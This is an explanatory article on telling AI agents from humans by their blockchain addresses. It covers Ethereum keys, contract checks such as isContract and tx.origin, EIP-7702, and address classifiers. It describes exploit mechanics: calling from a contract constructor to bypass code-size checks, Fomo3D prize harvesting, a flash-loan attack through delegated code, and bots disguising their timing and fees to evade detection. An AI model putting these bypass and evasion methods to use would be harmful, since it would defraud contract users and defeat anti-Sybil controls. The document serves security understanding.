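# Telling AI agents from humans by their blockchain addresses, and why operator-identity checks are hard

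## What a blockchain address reveals about who controls it

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions with no bank or other central party in charge. Many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it and update them by the same rules. The nodes add transactions in batches called blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, which makes old entries very hard to alter. Ethereum, one of the best-known blockchains, started in 2015. It records balances of a currency, ether (ETH), and also stores and runs programs, so people can use it to lend, trade and vote as well as pay each other.

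Anyone can open an Ethereum account without giving a name. Other people see only the account's address, a string of 42 characters, and its transactions, which are all public. For years, people and fairly simple scripts sent these transactions. Now some are sent by AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out. Someone dealing with an address may want to know whether a person or an agent is behind it and, if it is an agent, who runs it. The address doesn't reveal either, because the signature on a transaction proves only that the signer had the account's private key.

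### Keys, addresses and signatures

To create an account, wallet software picks a random number, the private key, which is 64 hexadecimal characters long (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). It then calculates a second number, the public key, from the private key by arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Finally, it runs the public key through Keccak-256, a hash function that turns any input into a fixed-length output, and keeps the last 20 bytes. Those 20 bytes, with "0x" in front, are the address. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, nobody can derive the private key from the public key, so the owner can share the address freely. Generating the keys and address is free and can happen on the owner's own machine, and no office keeps a list of who made which key.

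Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* compares the private key to a password and the address to an account number. The comparison is limited because a bank knows its customer and can reset a stolen password, while Ethereum has no one to do either. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) calls signing authority a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it can use it, as with a banknote.

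To send a transaction, the wallet hashes the instructions and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone who has the instructions and the signature can calculate the public key, and from that the address. *Ethereum*, Wood's formal specification of the network, defines the sender this way. The signed transaction has no separate entry for the sender, so each node works it out from the signature. If a forger changes the recipient or the amount, the same calculation gives a different address, almost certainly an empty one.

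A valid signature therefore proves that someone or something with access to the key authorised these exact instructions. *Transactions*, another page of the documentation, makes the stronger claim that the transaction could only have come from the sender, which is true if "the sender" means whoever can use the key. A thief, a business partner or a program with a copy of the key can produce an equally valid signature.

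### Two kinds of account

Ethereum has two kinds of account: externally owned accounts (EOAs), which are controlled by a private key, and contract accounts, which are controlled by program code stored on the blockchain, called a smart contract. A contract account has no private key and acts only when a transaction triggers it. Both kinds of account have addresses in the same 42-character form, but anyone can look up whether an address has code.

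Whether an account is an externally owned account (EOA) or a contract account doesn't show whether a person or software controls it. *Ethereum accounts* defines an EOA as controlled by "anyone with the private keys", which includes software. This is a better definition than the one in *Transactions*, which describes an EOA as an account that a human manages. People also use contract accounts, as wallets with spending limits or several signatories.

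A basic EOA gives its owner no way to grant a script limited powers, but the owner can give the script the whole key, and the script can then sign as the owner would. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EOA's single-key design makes automated or delegated execution impossible at the protocol level, but this is true only of delegation with limited powers.

The distinction between the two kinds of account has also become less clear. Ethereum's developers specify changes to the network in numbered documents called Ethereum Improvement Proposals, or EIPs. *EIP-3607* (Feist, Khovratovich and van der Wijden, 2021) requires nodes to reject any transaction whose sender has code. The rule guards against an attacker who finds a private key and a contract that share one address, a search of about 2^80 operations that the proposal estimated would cost roughly 10 billion dollars.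 The attacker could then lure money into a harmless-looking contract and spend it with the key. A later change, EIP-7702, lets the owner of an EOA point the account at a contract's code, so an address with code may now also have a private key. Such accounts are exempt from the earlier rule and can still send transactions.

Some contract wallets use a standard called ERC-4337, which Xia and colleagues describe. Users pass signed requests to intermediaries called bundlers, who submit them in batches. The recorded sender is then the bundler, so an observer has to read the call's data to find the user's account.

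### What a node checks and what the chain keeps

Wood lists five tests that a transaction must pass before a node executes it:

1. It has the right format, with no stray bytes at the end.
2. The signature is valid.
3. Its nonce, a counter of the sender's transactions, matches the account's current count. This stops anyone from replaying an old transaction.
4. Its gas limit covers the minimum that the transaction will use. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum measures computation.
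5. The account holds enough ether for the up-front cost.

That cost is the gas limit times the gas price, plus any ether the transaction sends. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas. At 200 gwei a unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), the fee is 0.0042 ETH, so an account must hold at least 1.0042 ETH to send 1 ETH. Ethereum has since changed how it sets fees, but the checks remain. The Ethereum Foundation's *Test Transaction* describes software tests of the nonce, the balance and the gas limit for Osaka, a recent version of the network.

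None of these tests checks for a human. Wood wrote in the specification that the party outside the system who constructs a transaction would presumably be human, with software as a tool, but nodes don't check this assumption. Another version of the text, excerpted in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, applies the assumption to the "ultimate" external actor. Under that wording, a program could send the transaction as long as a human was ultimately behind it, which nodes don't check either.

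To see what remains on the blockchain's record after a trade, suppose someone swaps $50 worth of USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, for ether on an exchange that runs as a smart contract. They have already given the contract permission to take the USDC.

| Recorded item | What it holds | In the 50-dollar swap |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Address that nodes calculate from the signature | The trader's address |
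| Recipient | Address that receives the transaction | The exchange contract |
| Value | Ether sent along | 0, since the payment is in USDC |
| Call data | Function to run, and its inputs | The swap function, 50 USDC, the least ether to accept |
| Nonce | Position in the sender's sequence | 118 |
| Gas limit and fee | Most computation allowed, and price per unit | The wallet's usual settings |
| Signature | Proof that the key authorised all this | Three numbers |
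| Time | Timestamp of the block | When the block came into being |

The timestamp belongs to the whole block, so it doesn't show when anyone decided on the trade. The record also doesn't include the device, the person, any AI model or its instructions, or the reason for the trade. A sender can often add text to the call data, such as "sent by an AI agent", but anyone can write that, and no node checks whether it is true.

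### Bots, agents and the people behind them

A bot, as the word is used here, is any software that sends transactions automatically, with or without an AI model. Every AI agent that sends its own transactions is thus a bot, while a ten-line script that buys ether every Monday is a bot and not an AI agent. (Researchers who classify addresses need a narrower, measurable definition.)

Other sources use "agent" in different ways. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) notes that the word historically meant any software that pursues a human's goal on its own, and that it now often refers to systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets its scope by financial power instead. A simple script that can move assets may fall within that scope, while a very autonomous customer-service chatbot that cannot create an obligation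 falls outside it. This suits a study of payments but is less useful to someone who wants to know whether an AI model made a decision, because it puts the Monday script and a reasoning model in the same class.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it, while its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a company runs an agent on its servers to trade with a customer's savings, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. Someone who runs an agent at home for their own account is both. Gong adds that the chain of delegation can be longer, since the agent may depend on one firm's AI model, another's data and a third's wallet service.

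Because keys are random and accounts are free, one operator can create a thousand addresses in an afternoon, and nothing in the addresses will show that they belong together. When the operator presents them as independent participants, they are called Sybil identities, named after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. An operator-identity check is any test meant to establish who runs the agent behind an address, or whether two addresses have the same operator.

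"Who is behind this address?" can thus mean three different things:

- Who controls the key?
- Who or what chose the transaction?
- Who is responsible for it?

A signature shows that some holder of the key took part in a transaction, but not how many holders exist. It also doesn't show whether a person or software chose the transaction, because that choice happens off the chain, in somebody's head or on somebody's server. Responsibility for the transaction depends on contracts and law. According to Gong, the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software does all the work. No field in the transaction names that principal.

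### One swap, four senders

The 50-dollar swap can happen in at least four ways. A person might see that ether has become cheaper, open a wallet app and make the swap. A script might swap 50 USDC automatically because the price has fallen below a preset level. An AI agent might read the market news and propose the swap, which its owner then approves on a phone. Or an agent with a general goal, such as keeping a fifth of its owner's savings in ether, might choose the moment and the amount and sign with no one watching.

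| Sender | Who or what can sign | What chose the swap | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The person | The person | The person |
| Fixed script | The script, and anyone else with the key | A rule that a person set in advance | Normally whoever runs the script |
| Agent with approval | The owner | The agent proposed, the owner accepted | The owner, perhaps with the agent's supplier |
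| Agent alone | The agent's software, and anyone else with the key | The AI model, within its goal | The operator or the principal, depending on their agreement and the law |

Each of the four can produce the same row in the ledger. They use the same key and exchange contract, and the call data contains the same function and the same 50 USDC. If the wallet settings match, so do the gas limit and the fee. Even the signatures can be identical, because common signing software derives them from only the key and the message. A node that received the transaction would have no way to distinguish the senders. Over hundreds of transactions the four might show different habits, which address classifiers rely on, but one swap reveals very little about those habits.

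The four cases are also points on a scale, which researchers divide in different ways. In *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) sort agents by whether the user gives them a question to answer, an instruction to follow (such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap", an exchange), or a goal to pursue over many steps. They described the goal-directed kind as largely experimental. Xia and colleagues use three levels, assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. Alqithami uses five patterns, from agents that only read data, through delegated execution and autonomous signing, to groups of agents that work together. Transactions don't record any of these labels, and an owner can change an agent's level by changing a setting.

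People who approve an agent's transactions vary in how much they actually decide. Call data reaches the signer as a long string of hexadecimal characters, and *Transactions* warns of "blind signing", in which people approve a transaction without being able to tell what it will do. Newer wallets can translate the string into a sentence that gives the tokens and the amounts. An owner who routinely taps "approve" without reading that sentence has arguably left the decision to the agent, but the resulting signatures are as valid as those of an owner who reads it and sometimes refuses.

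An address can also move between categories. The owner might make transaction 118 by hand, leave 119 to the agent, and then change the amount in the agent's next proposal before signing it as 120. Whether the address is operated by a human or an agent therefore depends on the transaction, and 120 is hard to classify even on its own because both contributed to it.

### Why people want the distinction

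People still have practical reasons to ask who controls an address, and different reasons call for different facts. A project that rations a scarce token, rewards early users, or wants each person to have one vote needs to know how many separate people are behind its addresses. For these purposes, a thousand Sybil addresses do the same damage whether a script or a language model runs them, while an agent that makes one honest claim for one real person may do none.

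Market analysts who count active addresses as users will count an operator once for each active address it controls, and they cannot tell from the chain how much of the trading comes from AI agents. Xia and colleagues report an estimate of 8.6 billion dollars for the total market valuation of blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024, but a valuation does not show how many agents there were or how many transactions they sent.

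The stakes are higher for accountability because transactions are final and people foresee serious harms from agents that hold cryptocurrency. Gong's list of what a market needs to know about an agent's payment includes who authorised it and what limits the agent was under. Someone who has lost money to an address needs a person or company to pursue. The operator's name would help even if nobody found out what chose the transaction, whereas proof that an AI model chose it would not identify anyone to pursue.

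## Smart contracts that tried to admit only ordinary accounts

Ethereum doesn't record whether a person or a program chose a transaction, but a smart contract can get some information about the type of account that calls it. Projects that sold or gave away new tokens tried to use this to keep out automated buyers. Their contracts accepted calls from externally owned accounts (EOAs), the ordinary kind with a private key, and rejected calls from other contracts.

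Bulk collection was a real problem for these projects. In the usual free distribution, or airdrop, a contract sends tokens to any address that claims them during a set period, and each address can claim only once. But addresses are free, and a contract can create more contracts, each with its own address. Di Angelo and Salzer's *Collateral Use of Deployment Code for Smart Contracts in Ethereum* describes a 2018 transaction in which a contract created 40 others in a row to claim the same free token, pass their shares to a single account and destroy themselves. By March 2019, about 2.5 million of these throwaway contracts had collected 178 kinds of token for 8,434 beneficiaries, or roughly 300 contracts per beneficiary. Some developers offered a service in which anyone could call their contract to create claimants in bulk, and the last claimant in each batch sent its tokens to the developer.

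Refusing all contracts seemed an obvious remedy. Many projects that gave away tokens adopted it, according to *Bypass Contract Check*, a page in the developer documentation for Conflux, another blockchain.

### Two tests of the caller

The no-code test checks whether the caller's address has any code. The contract uses an Ethereum instruction, `EXTCODESIZE`, to get the number of bytes of code at the address, and accepts the call only if that number is zero. OpenZeppelin, which publishes a widely used library of contract code, once recommended this test and included a ready-made version, `isContract()`, in the library. Thousands of contracts used `isContract()`, according to EVM Threat Models' *Opcode Summary*. The developers of Fomo3D, a gambling game, named their version `isHuman`. Even Apriorit, a software company that explained the flaw in Fomo3D's test, contrasted "a contract address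 and a human address", although an address without code doesn't necessarily belong to a person.

The origin test compares two values that a contract can read during a call, `msg.sender`, the account that made the call, and `tx.origin`, the account that started the whole transaction. Suppose Alice's EOA calls contract A, which then calls contract B. In B, `msg.sender` is A and `tx.origin` is Alice's EOA. If B requires `tx.origin == msg.sender`, it rejects this call, but a direct call from Alice's EOA would pass. Contracts cannot start transactions, so this test admitted only EOAs.

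### Why a contract under construction has no code

The no-code test has a gap, because a contract can act before its code is in place. Creating a contract involves two pieces of code. The first, the constructor, runs once. The second is the code that stays at the new address, and nodes store it there only when the constructor has finished. In the meantime the constructor can call other contracts, and those calls come from the new address. An attacker could therefore proceed like this:

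1. The attacker's EOA sends a transaction that creates a contract.
2. The constructor starts running and calls the token contract.
3. The token contract checks the size of the code at the caller's address, gets zero, and hands over the tokens.
4. The constructor forwards the tokens to the attacker and destroys the new contract.

Consensys' *extcodesize checks*, a page of security advice for developers, labels the test "bad" for this reason. OpenZeppelin's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two more cases in which an address has no code but isn't an EOA: a contract there may have destroyed itself, or someone may create one there later. The origin test does detect a contract that calls from its constructor, because `tx.origin` is the attacker's EOA and `msg.sender` is the new contract, so the two don't match.

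Fomo3D's players exploited the gap on a large scale. The game awarded prizes by a supposedly random draw, calculated from data about the current block and the caller's address. `isHuman` was supposed to stop contracts from doing the same calculation and playing only when they would win. But a new contract's address depends only on its creator's address and a counter, so an attacker's code could work out which of its future contracts would have a winning address. It created throwaway contracts until the counter reached the right number, then played from the constructor of the winning one. Di Angelo and Salzer counted about 62,000 self-destructing contracts that interacted with Fomo3D or one of its 50 clones. In a betting game called Poker, which relied on the same test, one contract staked 0.2 ether, won twice in a row and returned almost 0.8 ether.

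### Whom the tests let in

Closing the constructor gap would not have turned either test into a test for humans, as four kinds of caller show:

| Caller | No-code test | Origin test |
|---|---|---|
| Person with an EOA | Admits | Admits |
| Script with an EOA | Admits | Admits |
| Person with a contract wallet | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attacking contract | Refuses, unless it calls from its constructor | Refuses |

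Both tests check account type, so they admit the script and refuse the person with a contract wallet. They also admit an AI agent with its own EOA. The harvester with 40 contracts could switch to 40 EOAs, fund each with a little ether for fees, claim from each and then collect the tokens. That takes many transactions instead of one, which is tedious by hand but easy to script.

The refusals hurt people who had chosen contract wallets for safety. According to a thread on OpenZeppelin's forum, *Document the adverse effects of isContract*, the token exchange service Anyswap could not work with the Gnosis Safe, Argent and Ambire wallets because it rejected addresses that had code. Such tests also prevented developers from building services that call existing contracts, one of the main attractions of smart contracts. OpenZeppelin now strongly discourages blocking contracts, and it removed `isContract()`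 from its library in October 2023.

Developers have suggested replacements that rely on signatures. A reply in another forum thread, *Add back EIP-1052 isContract function with a different name*, argued that the only reliable way to check that an account isn't a contract is to ask for a signed message. The signature shows that the account has a private key, but a script can sign a message as easily as a transaction. The design in *Human-first NFT mints* moves the decision off the chain. The token contract releases a token only to a caller who presents a signature from the project's server over the caller's address, the token's number and the contract's address. The server can withhold that signature until a visitor passes a test of the project's choosing. That test may check for a human, although a person who passes it can still leave the purchase to software.

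### What the origin test was good for

The origin test was useful against attacks that need several steps in one transaction. A flash loan lets anyone borrow a very large sum without collateral, but if they don't repay it by the end of the transaction, the whole transaction is reversed. An attacker can borrow the money, use it to distort a price, trade with a victim contract at that price, and repay the loan. Only a contract could run these steps in a fixed order with nothing in between, so the attacker could not use a victim contract that accepted only direct calls from EOAs.

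The test also helped with games like Fomo3D, because a person signing a transaction doesn't yet know the data of the block that will contain it. Its third use was to guard against reentrancy, in which a contract calls back into another one that is still processing an earlier call and has only partly updated its records.

These uses all depended on an EOA being limited to one call per transaction, not on the caller being human. That limit ended in 2025.

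### How EIP-7702 changed ordinary accounts

People who wanted the features of a contract wallet used to have to create one and move their assets to its address. Creating a basic one takes about 381,000 units of gas, roughly 18 times as much as a plain transfer, according to Xia and colleagues. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) changed Ethereum to let an EOA run a contract's code while keeping its own address. The change took effect on 7 May 2025 as part of the Pectra upgrade.

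The account's owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the owner, or anyone else willing to pay the fee, includes it in a new type of transaction. Nodes check that the account has no code and that the authorisation isn't an old one, then write 23 bytes into the account's code field: the marker `0xef0100`, followed by the contract's 20-byte address. Any call to the account then runs that contract's code with the account's own address and balance, until the owner names a different contract or clears the field by naming the zero address.

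The owner can now combine several steps in one transaction, let someone else pay the fee, or give software limited permissions. The private key still gives full control of the account. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024), a further draft change, would make it possible to stop the key from sending transactions. An account that began as an EOA could then be controlled by code alone.

`EXTCODESIZE` returns 23 for an account with such a pointer, so the no-code test refuses it. The origin test's answer depends on who started the transaction:

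| How an EOA with a pointer calls the contract | No-code test | Origin test |
|---|---|---|
| The owner signs a transaction that calls it directly | Refuses | Admits |
| The account starts the transaction, and its borrowed code makes the call | Refuses | Admits |
| Someone else starts the transaction, and the account's borrowed code makes the call | Refuses | Refuses |

People who upgrade their EOAs therefore fail the no-code test, while a script with a plain EOA still passes. The origin test still shows that the caller has a private key and started the transaction, but the account's delegated code can now make other calls before and after the one being tested.

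### What happened to contracts that relied on the tests

EIP-7702 acknowledges this in its security section. Letting the account that starts a transaction also run borrowed code can break protections that rely on `tx.origin` to stop single-transaction attacks or reentrancy. Buterin and colleagues judged the risks acceptable. They had searched for contracts on Ethereum that used the origin test, and found many that used it only to check whether the caller was an EOA, some that used it to stop single-transaction attacks, and none that used it against reentrancy, though they noted that the search was not exhaustive. They argued that the first group was unaffected, and that relying on the test to stop single-transaction attacks was already bad practice, since whoever assembles a block can order its transactions to carry out a similar attack across several of them. They could have forbidden the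 sender of a transaction from using borrowed code, but people would then have needed someone else's help to combine two steps.

Later evidence suggests the second group was large. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, searched the published source code of Ethereum contracts and found origin tests in 15,020 of them. They classed 8,254 as defences against flash loans. That figure is probably too high, because they counted any test on a publicly callable function that appeared to move assets or be critical for security. This could include a test in a token sale meant only to keep contracts out. Only about a thousand of the contracts were still active.

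An attacker exploited this change on Polygon, a blockchain that also adopted EIP-7702. A contract there called QuickConverter protected its conversion function with an origin test. According to a comment in its code, the test was meant to make flash-loan attacks harder. The attacker took out a flash loan through one contract and sent the money to an EOA that had borrowed code from a second contract. The borrowed code then called the conversion function. The EOA passed the test because it had started the transaction, and the victims lost 13,789 WMATIC, a token that represents Polygon's own currency.

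In data from seven blockchains up to 15 July 2025, Huang and colleagues found 124 malicious contracts built for attacks of this kind, all on Polygon, Base or Binance's chain and none on Ethereum itself. Buterin and colleagues' judgement therefore appears to have held up on Ethereum for the first ten weeks, though the search relied on the standard function names of flash-loan services and could have missed attacks that worked differently.

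The new pointers are also a poor sign of automation. By the same date, owners of EOAs on the seven chains had signed about 3.7 million authorisations. Huang and colleagues linked 63% of these to contracts that steal from the account, typically by forwarding any money that arrives. Many of these owners had been tricked into signing. An EOA with code may therefore belong to someone with a modern wallet, the victim of a scam, or an attacker.

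The code may also have changed since the transaction an observer is studying. Some attackers pointed their accounts at harmless contracts after the attack, so anyone who checked later would have seen nothing suspicious. To find these accounts, Huang and colleagues had to go through every authorisation each one had ever made.

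## Classifying addresses by their transaction history

The account-type tests checked what kind of account had made a single call. An address's whole history can also reveal its operator's habits. People sleep, type round numbers and often accept the fee their wallet suggests, while a program can trade at any hour and calculate every amount to the last decimal place. Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to detect these differences. The classifiers don't need the owner's cooperation because the history is public.

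Classifiers can detect a good deal of automation from an address's transaction history, but nobody appears to have solved the separate problem of telling an AI agent from a simple script.

### A bot detector built on two weeks of Ethereum

Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, used machine learning to look for bots of all kinds. They took 100,000 consecutive blocks from September 2022, about two weeks of activity, and selected the 270 EOAs that sent a transaction in the last two blocks. Two annotators independently labelled each one "bot" or "human", using information from the web, blockchain data services, and statistics and graphs of the address's activity. They disagreed about 31 addresses, which a third annotator settled. The final labels were 137 bots and 133 humans.

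The two annotators agreed on 239 addresses, or 88.5%. Two annotators labeling by coin toss would agree about half the time, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Here it is roughly (0.885 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then calculated 83 numbers, called features, from each address and its transactions, and gave the features and labels to several learning algorithms. One was a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts addresses with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the longest gap between transactions was under three hours, and the forest combines the trees' classifications. To test the forest, the researchers split the 270 addresses into 20 parts, trained it on 19 and tested it on the other, and repeated this until they had tested it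 on every part.

The forest gave the same label as the annotators for 83% of addresses, with a confidence interval from 77% to 88%. Of the addresses it classified as bots, 87% had the bot label, and it found 77% of all the bots. Classifying every address as a bot would have been right 51% of the time.

### Sleep, round numbers and gas

To measure sleep, Niedermayer and colleagues divided each address's history into two-day periods, found the longest gap between transactions in each period, and averaged these gaps. Someone who trades all day and sleeps for eight hours will score at least eight hours, while a bot that sends a transaction every ten minutes will score ten minutes.

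Another feature measures how evenly an address spreads its transactions over the day. It is the entropy of the hours, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of transactions sent in each hour. An address that always sends in the same hour scores 0, one equally active in eight hours scores ln 8 (about 2.1), and one equally active in all 24 hours scores ln 24 (about 3.2).

Transaction amounts can also help distinguish people from programs. Ethereum records ether to 18 decimal places, and a person is more likely to type 0.5 than 0.483920174650012345. The researchers treated an amount as round if all its digits after the seventh significant one were zero, and compared how many amounts were round with how many were not. They also checked the amounts against Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many naturally occurring datasets begin with a 1.

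Other features described the gas limits and gas prices the sender set. A few came from the address itself, such as its number of leading zeros. Some operators generate keys until they find an address with many leading zeros, because these addresses can slightly reduce fees.

The researchers ranked the features by importance using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushed each prediction towards "bot" or "human". The top five were the entropy of the hours of activity, the number of transactions per block, the frequency of transactions while the address was active, the highest gas price paid, and the sleep gap. Round amounts were not among them. Activity spread around the clock, a high peak gas price and short sleep gaps all pushed the prediction towards "bot".

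Gas settings were more useful for distinguishing types of bots. The researchers tested the features on bots that seek maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. The forest sorted addresses into three types of MEV bot and a fourth group for the others with 77% accuracy, relying mostly on gas limits.

### What the 83% measures

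The 83% figure measures the classifier's agreement with annotators, who could not see who or what had sent the transactions. They labeled each address from statistics and graphs of its activity, and the classifier learned from some of the same patterns. If the annotators took round-the-clock trading as a sign of a bot, the classifier would learn to do the same and would score well even on addresses they had mislabeled. Checking for such errors would require addresses whose operators had disclosed how they ran them.

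Niedermayer and colleagues also defined bots broadly, counting an EOA as a bot if it had ever sent a transaction that software prepared and sent without human oversight, even if all its other transactions were manual. Among the four senders of the 50-dollar swap, the fixed script and the agent that acts alone would both count as bots. The agent whose owner approves each trade would probably count as human, since approval is a form of oversight. The study has no separate class for AI agents. Its data come from two months before the release of ChatGPT, so few if any of the 137 bots are likely to have used a language model.

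Many of the bots belonged to centralised exchanges, companies that hold customers' coins and trade on their behalf. When the researchers grouped addresses by their features, without using the labels, two large groups consisted mainly of exchange wallets and the deposit wallets that exchanges use to collect customers' money. These groups contained 77 of the 137 bots. An exchange wallet that processes payments all day looks very different from a person's wallet, so a classifier can do well on such addresses and still be poor at finding a bot that trades a few times a day.

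The sample also favoured busy addresses, as the researchers acknowledged. An address that sent a transaction in every block was certain to be included, while one that sent a single transaction during the two weeks had a 2 in 100,000 chance. Just over half the senders in the two sampled blocks were bots, but the share among all Ethereum addresses could be far lower.

### Bots that try to look like users

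Someone collecting airdrops with hundreds of Sybil addresses has a reason to disguise them, unlike an exchange. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) tested classifiers on data up to May 2022 from 15,813 Ethereum addresses: 9,790 ordinary users, 2,313 Sybil bots and 3,710 MEV bots. The labels for users and Sybil bots came from an investigation by Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between blockchains.

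The researchers worried that classifiers would learn shortcuts. For example, most users of the art marketplace OpenSea were human, so a classifier could do well by checking for OpenSea's contract and ignoring how the address behaved. They removed transactions with contracts that revealed the type of user in this way, which reduced the number of transactions by 21.8%, and trained the classifiers on the rest.

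The best overall model, an ensemble of decision trees, classified 87% of addresses correctly. Labeling every address an ordinary user would have scored 62%. But even the model that found the most Sybil bots caught only 59% of them, and it misclassified 18% of the ordinary users. The labels may also contain errors, since any Sybil address that Hop's investigators missed could be labeled an ordinary user.

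What an address did was a better clue to whether an agent or a human ran it than the order of its transactions. Ordinary users' transactions were more varied than agents'. When Bartnicki and Chudziak shuffled each address's history, the score of one model designed to process sequences fell by only about 4%.

### A study of known bots on Solana

Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied far more transactions in *Demystifying Solana Bots*. Solana is a blockchain whose very low fees make it cheap to send transactions in bulk. The researchers took the top 100 addresses from the public leaderboards of each of two bot services. Trojan lets customers automate trades through the messaging app Telegram. SolanaMevBot looks for arbitrage, the profit from buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. The 200 addresses sent more than 44 million transactions in October 2025.

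The researchers described each address by how often it sent transactions, how many it sent, how many succeeded, how much it paid in fees and how many different tokens it handled. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar addresses, which produced four groups and left 42 addresses unassigned.

| Addresses in cluster | Typical rate | Success | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | One every 31 seconds | Below 20% for most addresses | Arbitrage across several exchanges |
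| 11 | 1.4 a second | Below 20% for most addresses | Arbitrage in a few specialised markets |
| 12 | One every 2 seconds | 92% on average | Arbitrage through a service that finds the best route |
| 102 | One every 17 minutes | 99.5% on average | Trading on Pump.fun, a platform for new tokens |

The clusters matched the services well. All the Trojan addresses that the algorithm assigned to a cluster were in the largest one, while 56 of the 62 assigned SolanaMevBot addresses were in the other three. The researchers then collected addresses from February 2026 and matched each one to its nearest neighbours in the original data. All 100 addresses from Axiom, another trading service, were in the Pump.fun cluster. The 100 newer SolanaMevBot addresses fitted less well, with 33 belonging to no cluster and 20 to the Pump.fun one.

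Zheng and colleagues usefully describe how known bots behave, but they had no human comparison group, so their results can't show how to separate bots from people. If someone spent an evening buying new tokens on Pump.fun by hand, with a trade every quarter of an hour, and nearly all the trades went through, their address might well land in the largest cluster. The study gives no way to estimate how often that would happen, so membership of the cluster is not evidence that an address is a bot.

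### Why AI agents and scripts are hard to separate

As of October 2026, no published classifier appears to separate AI agents from fixed scripts by their blockchain transactions. One obstacle is the lack of labeled addresses. An annotator can reasonably guess that an address is automated, but has little evidence of whether the automation includes a language model.

The way bots are built also makes their addresses hard to classify. Besides the 200 addresses, Zheng and colleagues examined the code of 586 Solana bot projects and found that most followed the same five stages: setup, gathering data, analysis, planning and decision, and execution. In an AI agent, the model would do much of its work in the planning stage, but the blockchain records only the results of execution, and the execution code can be the same with or without a model. One of the projects, Solana Agent Kit, provides ready-made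 functions for swaps and other operations that either an AI agent's planning software or a script could call.

Agents might still have recognisable habits over hundreds of trades, such as pauses while the model works or a more varied choice of tokens. Researchers could test this by running agents and scripts with the same goals and the same amount of money, then comparing their transaction histories. If they used their own addresses, they would know which ones agents controlled and which ones scripts controlled.

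### What happens when agents are rare

Even a classifier that could recognise AI agents would have trouble if agents were a small minority. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 addresses belong to agents, and that a classifier flags 83% of the agents (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 83% of the other addresses (its specificity). Both percentages are assumptions, borrowed for this example from the accuracy of the 2022 bot detector.

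| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Other addresses | 1,615 | 7,885 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,030 | 7,970 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 2,030 addresses, but only 415 of them belong to agents. About 20% of its flags are right, although it classifies about 83% of all addresses correctly. It wrongly flags 17% of the 9,500 addresses that don't belong to agents. That produces about 1,615 false flags, many more than the number of agents. In a sample that was half agents and half others, like the nearly even sample of bots and humans from 2022, 83% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

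Niedermayer and colleagues reported that the detector found 77% of bots and that 87% of its flags were right, which implies a specificity of about 88%. At those rates, roughly a quarter of the flags in the example would be right, which is similar to the earlier result. For 90% of its flags to be right while it still found 83% of the agents, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 46 of the 9,500 other addresses, a specificity of 99.5%.

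This assumes that the classifier mistakes scripts for agents no more often than it mistakes people for agents, but a bot detector is designed to flag scripts. If 2,000 of the other addresses belonged to scripts and the detector also flagged 83% of those, it would produce 2,935 false positives in total, and only about 12% of the addresses it flagged would belong to agents.

How much these false positives matter depends on the use. An investigator could start with the flagged addresses, where agents are four times as common as in the whole population. But a project that denied an airdrop to every flagged address would exclude 1,615 other addresses along with 415 agents.

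### Features that a sender can change

The sender chooses the timing, amount and fee of each transaction, so an operator who knows or guesses which features a classifier uses can adjust all three to make a bot look more like a person. A classifier trained on undisguised bots may therefore do much worse on disguised ones.

An arbitrage bot would lose money if it imitated people by stopping at night, because it competes with others for opportunities that may last seconds. A bot that has weeks to claim an airdrop loses almost nothing by waiting. The bots with the strongest reason to pass as people therefore often lose the least by doing so, which may partly explain why Sybil bots were so hard to find in the Hop data.

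A classifier can also mislabel people as agents. A person in a hurry may pay a high gas price, and several people in different time zones who share an account may keep it active around the clock.

### Why websites can recognise agents

Researchers have had much more success with AI agents that use websites. These agents click, scroll and fill in forms in a web browser for a user. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a seven-page site and had six agent systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, visit it 30 times each. They also recorded visits by 30 people and by three conventional crawlers, which are programs that follow links and collect pages.

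The site recorded the timing of requests, the opening messages of the encrypted connection, the headers that a browser sends with each request, and what the visitor did on the page. Some agents could be identified quickly. In 89% of requests from an agent called Browser Use, the headers contained combinations that no real browser would send. An agent called Skyvern filled in a form without pressing any keys.

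Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical network connections, but their mouse movements and typing differed. A classifier that used only the visitor's actions on the page identified all six agents and the human group without error. One that used only request timing was 86% accurate.

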